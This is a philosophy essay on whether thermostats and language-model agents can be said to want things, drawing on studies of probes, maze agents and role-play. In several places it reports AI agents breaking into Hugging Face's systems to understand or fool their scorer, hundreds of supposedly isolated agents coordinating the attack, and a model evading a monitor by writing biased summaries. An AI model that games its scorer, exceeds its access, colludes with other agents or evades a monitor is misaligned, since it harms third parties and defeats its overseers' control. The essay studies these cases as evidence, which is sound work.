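Someone who says that the Earth pirouettes around the Sun is using a metaphor. She doesn't believe that the Earth is a dancer, and she expects her listener to work out the likeness she has in mind. Many people would say that "the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees" works the same way, and Searle's as-if intentionality fits this reading. Figdor objects that it begs the question, because we can call the use metaphorical only if we already know that the verb can't literally apply. This objection is fair against someone who offers the metaphor as proof that thermostats want nothing, but it is weaker against a claim about what speakers mean, since we can ask them.

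On the third reading, the speaker is joining in a pretence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, develops this idea for what chatbots appear to say. He draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe, in which real objects serve as props that help determine what the players are to imagine. When children pretend that the floor is lava, the edge of the carpet determines where it is safe to stand. People often play such games because they are interested in the prop. If you tell a traveller that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you invite her to imagine that Italy is a boot so that she can find the town.

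Mallory thinks we treat chatbots in the same way. On his view, a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, because nobody intended to communicate anything by them, but in the game they mean what they would if a person had written them. His main example is ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had believed it was a person, she would have had other beliefs to match. She might have worried about switching it off at night, or thought she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life. More likely, she was like someone who cries at a play, and did not want a colleague watching.

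His argument concerns what machines say, but it extends easily to what they want. In the game, the thermostat is a creature that prefers a certain temperature, and the real dial determines which one. If the dial is turned to 12, it is correct to imagine that the creature wants 12.

Mallory's case for make-believe relies partly on the claim that the alternative is mass delusion. I doubt these are the only possibilities. Many people who say that a thermostat wants the room warm have probably never asked whether they believe it. Others may believe it in a very thin sense, as McCarthy did, without being deluded about what the thermostat can do.

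### "But not really"

We can tell the three readings apart by asking whether the speaker could add "but not really", and what else she would be willing to infer from the claim. Someone who says "Nora wants tea, but not really" takes back the claim she has just made, or at least suggests that Nora would prefer another drink. If a speaker can add "but not really" to a claim about a machine without taking the claim back, she did not mean it literally.

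| Reading | Effect of adding "but not really" | What the claim lets a listener predict |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | It withdraws the claim | Whatever would follow from a real want |
| Metaphor | The point survives | Only what follows from the intended likeness |
| Pretence | The point survives, though the game stops | Whatever the game and the real object support together |

You can sensibly say "The rock wants to fall, but not really" to someone holding up one end of a boulder. The sentence warns her that the rock will drop if she lets go, and adding "but not really" doesn't weaken the warning. She wouldn't also infer that the rock will try to wriggle out of her hands or would prefer a lower shelf. The sentence is a metaphor because it conveys one likeness and supports no further predictions. An Aristotelian who said that the rock seeks the ground by nature could not have added "but not really",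 since he meant it as physics. The tests therefore tell us about the speaker, and two people can use the same words about the same rock differently.

Talk of a thermostat wanting things is harder to classify. A lodger who says that it wants the room at 20 degrees will also say that it is working hard because somebody has left the window open, and that the candle has tricked it. He is drawing more than a single likeness, and his predictions are mostly right. But he would probably agree, if asked, that the thermostat doesn't really want anything, so his talk fits pretence best. McCarthy could not agree so easily, because he meant such talk literally and thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs and goals to a thermostat.

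Successful predictions can't show whether talk of a machine's wants is literal or make-believe. A literal claim about wants should support new predictions, but a good game of make-believe does too. A traveller who is told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can use that description to find the town.

### What engineers mean by "wants"

Programmers say that a function wants a list, meaning it won't work without one. Mechanics say that a car wants to pull to the left, meaning it will drift that way if the driver lets go of the wheel. The second use has become a loose convention among people who build or study complicated systems. In this sense, a system wants whatever its features tend to bring about when they have enough influence over events. Taken strictly, the convention implies that earthquakes want to knock down houses, though people mostly use it for systems whose workings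 are too complicated to follow but whose results they can predict.

There is nothing wrong with engineers saying what they mean by "wants", and it avoids some of the disputes about literal meaning. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor argues that people have no good reason to give a psychological verb a different reference for nonhumans unless they already treat humans as the standard. Engineers don't need such a reason, because they are defining their own term, not interpreting anyone else's.

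This sense can mislead a listener who takes it for the ordinary one. A refrigerator reliably warms the kitchen with the heat it removes from the food, so by the convention it wants a warm kitchen as much as it wants cold milk. In the ordinary sense, what someone wants is distinct from the side effects of getting it. Boiling the kettle adds to Nora's electricity bill, but she doesn't boil it to raise the bill. People can also want things, in the ordinary sense, that they never bring about. Hobbes wanted to square the circle but repeatedly produced failed proofs.

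The confusion can also affect how people think a machine should be treated. A programmer who says a software agent wants to keep running may mean only that it tends to act in ways that keep it running. A listener may conclude that switching it off would frustrate it. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, desire was one of the capacities that made up experience, and the more experience respondents attributed to a character, the more painful they thought it would be to harm it (a correlation of 0.85). But the programmer's remark gives no reason to think the agent has any experience.

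People can also make the opposite mistake. A listener who is sure that machines have no desires may dismiss the programmer's remark as a figure of speech and assume that the agent will stop when he tells it to. But the programmer was describing what the agent tends to do, and it may keep doing that whether or not it has desires.

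## Language models as a test of the accounts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents did it to steal the solutions to the tasks. In August, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work, rather than by stealing the answers.

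These two explanations of the break-in imply that the agents would have done different things next. An agent that wants the answers should stop once it has them, while an agent that wants to know how the scorer works should ignore the answers and keep looking. So evidence could favour one explanation over the other, but what METR's sentence means depends on what it takes to have a motive.

| Account | What METR's sentence claims | What would make it false |
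|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The agents' actions converged on finding out how the scorer worked, despite obstacles | They would have done the same things wherever those things led |
| Interpretivism | Crediting the agents with this aim predicts their behaviour best | Some other aim, or none, predicts it better |
| Realism | A state inside the agents represented this result and made them act | There was no such state, or it had no effect on what they did |
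| Theories based on pleasure | Finding out how the scorer worked would have pleased them | They can't feel pleasure |
| Fictionalism | In a game of make-believe, the agents are people with this aim | Their behaviour doesn't fit the story |

METR's records of the agents' behaviour are good evidence for the first two claims but poor evidence about pleasure. Understanding the scorer was also probably a means to something else, because the attack grew out of projects in which agents were looking for a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer. That doesn't make the motive less real. Nora wants the kettle to boil only because she wants tea, but she does want it to boil.

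### From predicting text to acting

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the model revises these lists over many layers, so that the list for "sat" in "the cat sat" comes to carry information about the cat. The model then uses the last list to calculate the probability of each possible next token. In the first stage of training, a program shows the model the beginning of an existing passage and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the real continuation more probable. People or other AI systems then rate the model's answers, and further adjustments make highly rated answers more likely. Engineers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and feeding the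 result of each command back to it as more text.

Because most of this training consists of predicting text, many people say a language model is just autocomplete and so can't want anything. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic could add that text prediction fully explains what the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if the sceptic counts understanding and answering questions among the things explained, the sceptic grants that the model does them, and that leaving them out assumes the conclusion.

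They also deny that a language model's odd mistakes show it has no mind. Young children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no desires.

Cappelen and Dever are right about both fallacies, but refuting a bad argument against wants doesn't show that language models have them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe their positive argument as direct, reasoning that language models can answer questions and make suggestions, so they have beliefs and desires. This argument relies heavily on how we ordinarily describe what chatbots do. Heider and Simmel's viewers gave equally natural descriptions of cardboard triangles, and those were false. A chatbot's behaviour is far richer than a triangle's, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it is a reason to look for other evidence.

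### What a model of Othello moves represents

Goldstein and Levinstein split the question into whether language models have inner states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the answer to the first is yes and that the second is still open.

One of their main examples is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and a model that had seen games with only three of these openings produced legal moves just as reliably after the fourth, so it had not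 simply memorised its games.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that states like these meet the conditions of several theories of representation. They carry information and affect what the model produces, and training selected for them because tracking the board helps predict moves. According to the teleosemantic theories described earlier, the states would then have content even if nobody intended them to.

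The Othello model learned to predict moves, whether or not they were good. It can represent a board on which black is about to lose without favouring either colour. Similarly, the detective in Anscombe's story could write a perfect list of what the shopper buys without wanting any of it.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines a desire as a representation of a target state to be achieved, or as a ranking of such states, and thinks we have good reasons to view many AI systems as having desires in this sense. He quotes the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". An accurate map helps someone get from Prague to Toronto, and an accurate map of the world could help a model predict text for similar reasons. List extends their conclusion to other stable states of the same kind.

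Experiments could show whether a model has a state that fits List's definition, but they couldn't show that the definition is correct. The definition requires so little that a thermostat's setting might fit it. Someone who thinks desire requires pleasure could accept every experimental result and still deny that the model wants anything.

List also differs from Dennett in treating successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but doesn't make her able to. On this view, METR's explanation could be false even if it fits everything the agents did.

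### Marion Starlight

Some people reply that a language model is more like a library than a librarian. Libraries contain a great deal of meaningful text but don't want anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald defend this view against one objection, then raise another that they think is harder to answer.

The first objection is that models produce sentences nobody has written before, which a library or photocopier can't do. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a new sentence can still get its meaning from people. Suppose a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from a list, producing "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because its words and grammar come from people who meant something by them.

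New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person, and give some facts about them. ChatGPT wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier writer had used it for him, so ChatGPT can't have borrowed that reference from the training text.

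On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. There would be no puzzle if ChatGPT had such an intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could belong to a person instead. The people who rated the model's answers are an unlikely source, since a model trained without those ratings could probably introduce names too. The model's makers need not have had the intention either, because they might have built the model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user might have intended the name to refer, but a random process could have produced the same prompt. And if a reader's interpretation were enough, a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before rain would be referring to rain.

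This argument is ingenious, but it depends on the name really referring to someone. Someone who thinks models intend nothing can say that "Marion Starlight" refers to no one and merely makes readers think of Robespierre, as a cloud can make someone think of a camel. Even if the name does refer, the argument supports only an intention to use a name in a certain way, which is much less than wanting to understand a scorer.

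Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretivists, at least, have a good case for crediting language models with beliefs and desires, though they don't claim to have settled the matter. They judge such an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances it covers and how easy it is to use. For example, if you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, you can predict that it will say Lu teaches students and reads French. In practice, nobody could work this out from the weights. Even a fact the model invents can support predictions. If it says, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, it will probably also say that her office is in Cambridge.

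Mistakes don't refute such an explanation unless they are too common, just as slips of the tongue don't show that people lack beliefs. But if the model contradicted itself about everything, an interpretivist would conclude that it believed nothing.

The example of Lu is mainly evidence about belief, but it also depends on the model wanting something. The belief predicts what the model will say only if the model is trying to answer the question rather than, say, write a comic story about an illiterate professor.

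### Aims that someone else supplied

Language model agents provide better evidence about wants than chatbots do, because they do more than talk. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a coding agent breaks a large task into smaller ones, and often writes out a plan and then follows it. But they also advise caution, partly because the agent's goals come from the user.

This reason seems weak. A plumber may want to stop a leak only because a customer asked him to, and he still wants to stop it. The reason also doesn't fit the Hugging Face case well, since the agents were told to complete security tasks. If METR is right, understanding the scorer was an aim they formed while working on those tasks.

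Another reason to doubt that language models want things is that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. That rules out wants that grow over the years, but a person who can't form new memories can still want tea. Goldstein and Levinstein's remaining worry, that what looks like a set of wants may be a patchwork of tendencies, is more serious. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what an agent does, and nothing clearly ranks them.

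A single tendency can also look like a plan. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit.

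Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a similar case, in which a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself to judge. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been trying to get round the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. The researchers would guess the latter because the training was so narrow, but they think only further tests could tell.

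Researchers could test METR's claim similarly by running the agents again in a closed copy of the test, either with the answers in plain view or with a full description of the scorer. An agent that wanted to understand the scorer should stop trying to break in if it gets the description, but should keep trying if it gets only the answers.

### A useless key

Researchers can make this sort of change exactly in maze experiments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on mazes drawn in text, where it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls, but it did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests it was responding to the task and not to some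 accidental feature of the layout.

In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, so the agent had to fetch a key first, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. But only about 3 moves in 100 were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. In other mazes, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent when there was no key.

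The agent may have wanted the key. The researchers suggest that it may have associated keys with progress, which they usually bring in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. Or it may have wanted only to reach the goal, and wrongly believed that it might need the key. Smith and colleagues explain that such cases are hard to settle because nobody knows which basic drives, if any, to assume in a language model, so we have to infer both its beliefs and its desires from its actions. With animals, we can usually assume a desire for food or safety and infer the beliefs from what they do. One test would be to tell the agent plainly that no door exists. If it then left the key alone, the false belief would be the better explanation.

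Failure raises a similar problem, because an agent may fail through lack of ability or lack of effort. The maze paper reports that Everitt and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that takes an agent's abilities into account. Suppose a task has two independent parts and a model can do each correctly nine times in ten. If it uses its abilities fully, it should complete both about 81 per cent of the time. If it completes both only 50 per cent of the time, it isn't using them fully. Another model that also succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but because it can't do the parts as reliably, may be trying as hard as it can. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models is distinct from performance and generalises across tasks. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't take ability into account.

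### Reading the maze from inside

An agent can also make a bad move because it is mistaken about where things are. To test for this, the maze researchers trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal numbers. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

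This is a good way to test for a goal, because it judges the agent by its own apparent beliefs. But the reconstructed mazes predicted its behaviour less well overall than the real ones, with an average of 83 per cent of its moves optimal in the reconstruction and 87 per cent in the real maze. We would expect the opposite if the agent were acting on exactly what the reconstruction shows. The researchers suggest that the method loses information by choosing a single square for the goal when the model's representation is vaguer. Allowing several candidate squares did improve the fit.

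They also tried to read the agent's plans. Just before the agent moved, a probe could predict the move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the agent had written out any reasoning, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So a little information about later moves was present early.

This is closer to what a realist about desire needs than the Othello board is, because a plan concerns what the agent is going to do. A plan is still not a want, since someone can plan a route for a friend without wanting to go anywhere. A realist also needs evidence that the inner state produces the behaviour. When the researchers altered the model's internal numbers where the probes had read them, one layer at a time, its choice of move didn't change. It changed only when they altered every layer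 at once, at the tokens that described the maze or just before the answer. So the probes found information that the agent had, but the experiments didn't show that the agent used it in that form.

### Wants that change with the prompt

Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it aims for, but we wouldn't expect the way someone turns the dial to matter. With language models, small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Goldstein and Levinstein credit this point to Shanahan and others, and think it may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If slightly rewording a question leads to quite different behaviour, it is hard to see that behaviour as a range of means to a single end.

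Goldstein and Levinstein cite ChatGPT's behaviour in the ultimatum game as evidence of planning. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. They take such behaviour to suggest that models can use game theory. But it could also show that earlier text in the conversation influences the model's later choices, which is the same sensitivity that counts against stable desires.

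One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. If you ask a model for a poem on Monday and start a new conversation to play chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. This fits how well models do each task. It doesn't help much when two wordings of the same request produce different aims, unless we accept that rewording a request creates a different agent.

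The other reply is that a single want, such as a want to please the user, lies behind all the variety. People also behave differently at work and at home without changing what they fundamentally want. But this explanation is useful only if it rules out some behavior. If we call whatever a model does an attempt to please, the explanation helps us predict no more than attributing wants to Dennett's lectern does. It would be more informative to predict what the model will do when pleasing the user conflicts with following the instructions.

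A want should persist through changes that are irrelevant to it. If Nora wants tea, she wants it whether her brother says "Shall I put the kettle on?" or "Do you fancy a cuppa?" Goldstein and Levinstein call for research on how well models' strategies in games hold up under different prompts. The rotated mazes are a small step in that direction, though they changed the problem's layout and not the wording of the request.

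### Playing a part

Shanahan has also suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, when a chatbot writes that it longs to be free, it is producing what a certain character would say, as an actor does. Smith and colleagues raise the same issue about deception. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is just following an instruction to play a deceiver.

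An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to kill the king, and one sign of this is that he doesn't use a real dagger. Smith and colleagues note that a language model in a purely conversational setting has no clear equivalent of using a real dagger, because all it does is say things. An agent with tools does have one, because it can issue real commands. If it issues them while playing a burglar, it actually breaks in. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face did the same harm whether or not they were only playing a part.

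The actor also has wants of his own, such as to be paid and to get home before midnight, which is why it makes sense to say that he is *only* playing Macbeth. When a language model plays a character, it is less clear whether it has wants of its own. If it has a stable want to please the user, that could explain its performance, as wanting to be paid explains the actor's, and the character's wants would be pretended. If it has no wants of its own, one could conclude that no real wants are present, just as there are none in a novel about a woman who longs to leave her husband. But the novelist determines what the woman does, whereas in an agent, a representation of what the character is after may itself determine the next command. That representation would then do much of what a desire does, even if it entered the system as part of a script.

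### Which thing has the want?

A thermostat is a single object, so anyone who thinks it wants something knows what has the want. In a language-model agent, the want could belong to the weights, a single conversation, or the character the model plays. The weights are the same in every conversation and do nothing until someone runs them. Planning happens within a conversation, which has a beginning and an end. A character may appear in many conversations and may share one with other characters.

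List holds that agency belongs to the whole system that the computer and its software produce, not to the computer. Similarly, it is a person who makes choices, not her brain, though she needs her brain to make them. This view rules out the hardware as the agent, but it doesn't settle whether the agent is the conversation or the character, since both are described at a higher level than the hardware.

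It seems wrong to attribute a want such as winning a game of chess to the weights, because the same weights may be producing a poem for someone else at that moment. But they might have a standing disposition to pursue a certain aim whenever a conversation allows it. A want to please users, if it exists, would be a disposition of this kind. Whether to call it a want is the same question as whether Ben wants his skates while he is asleep.

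Whether wants belong to conversations or to the weights affects how many wants there are. If they belong to conversations, a thousand copies of an agent with the same task have a thousand wants, and each ends when its conversation does. If they belong to the weights, there may be only one want, and closing a conversation doesn't end it.

METR's case adds the group as another candidate for having the aim. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to produce information for what METR calls the "collective". Perhaps each of those agents wanted the group to succeed, as a footballer may pass instead of shooting to help the team. Or perhaps the aim belonged to the group, as a company can aim to enter a market that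 few of its employees care about. METR's sentence is compatible with both readings, because its grammatical subject is the attack rather than the agents or the group.
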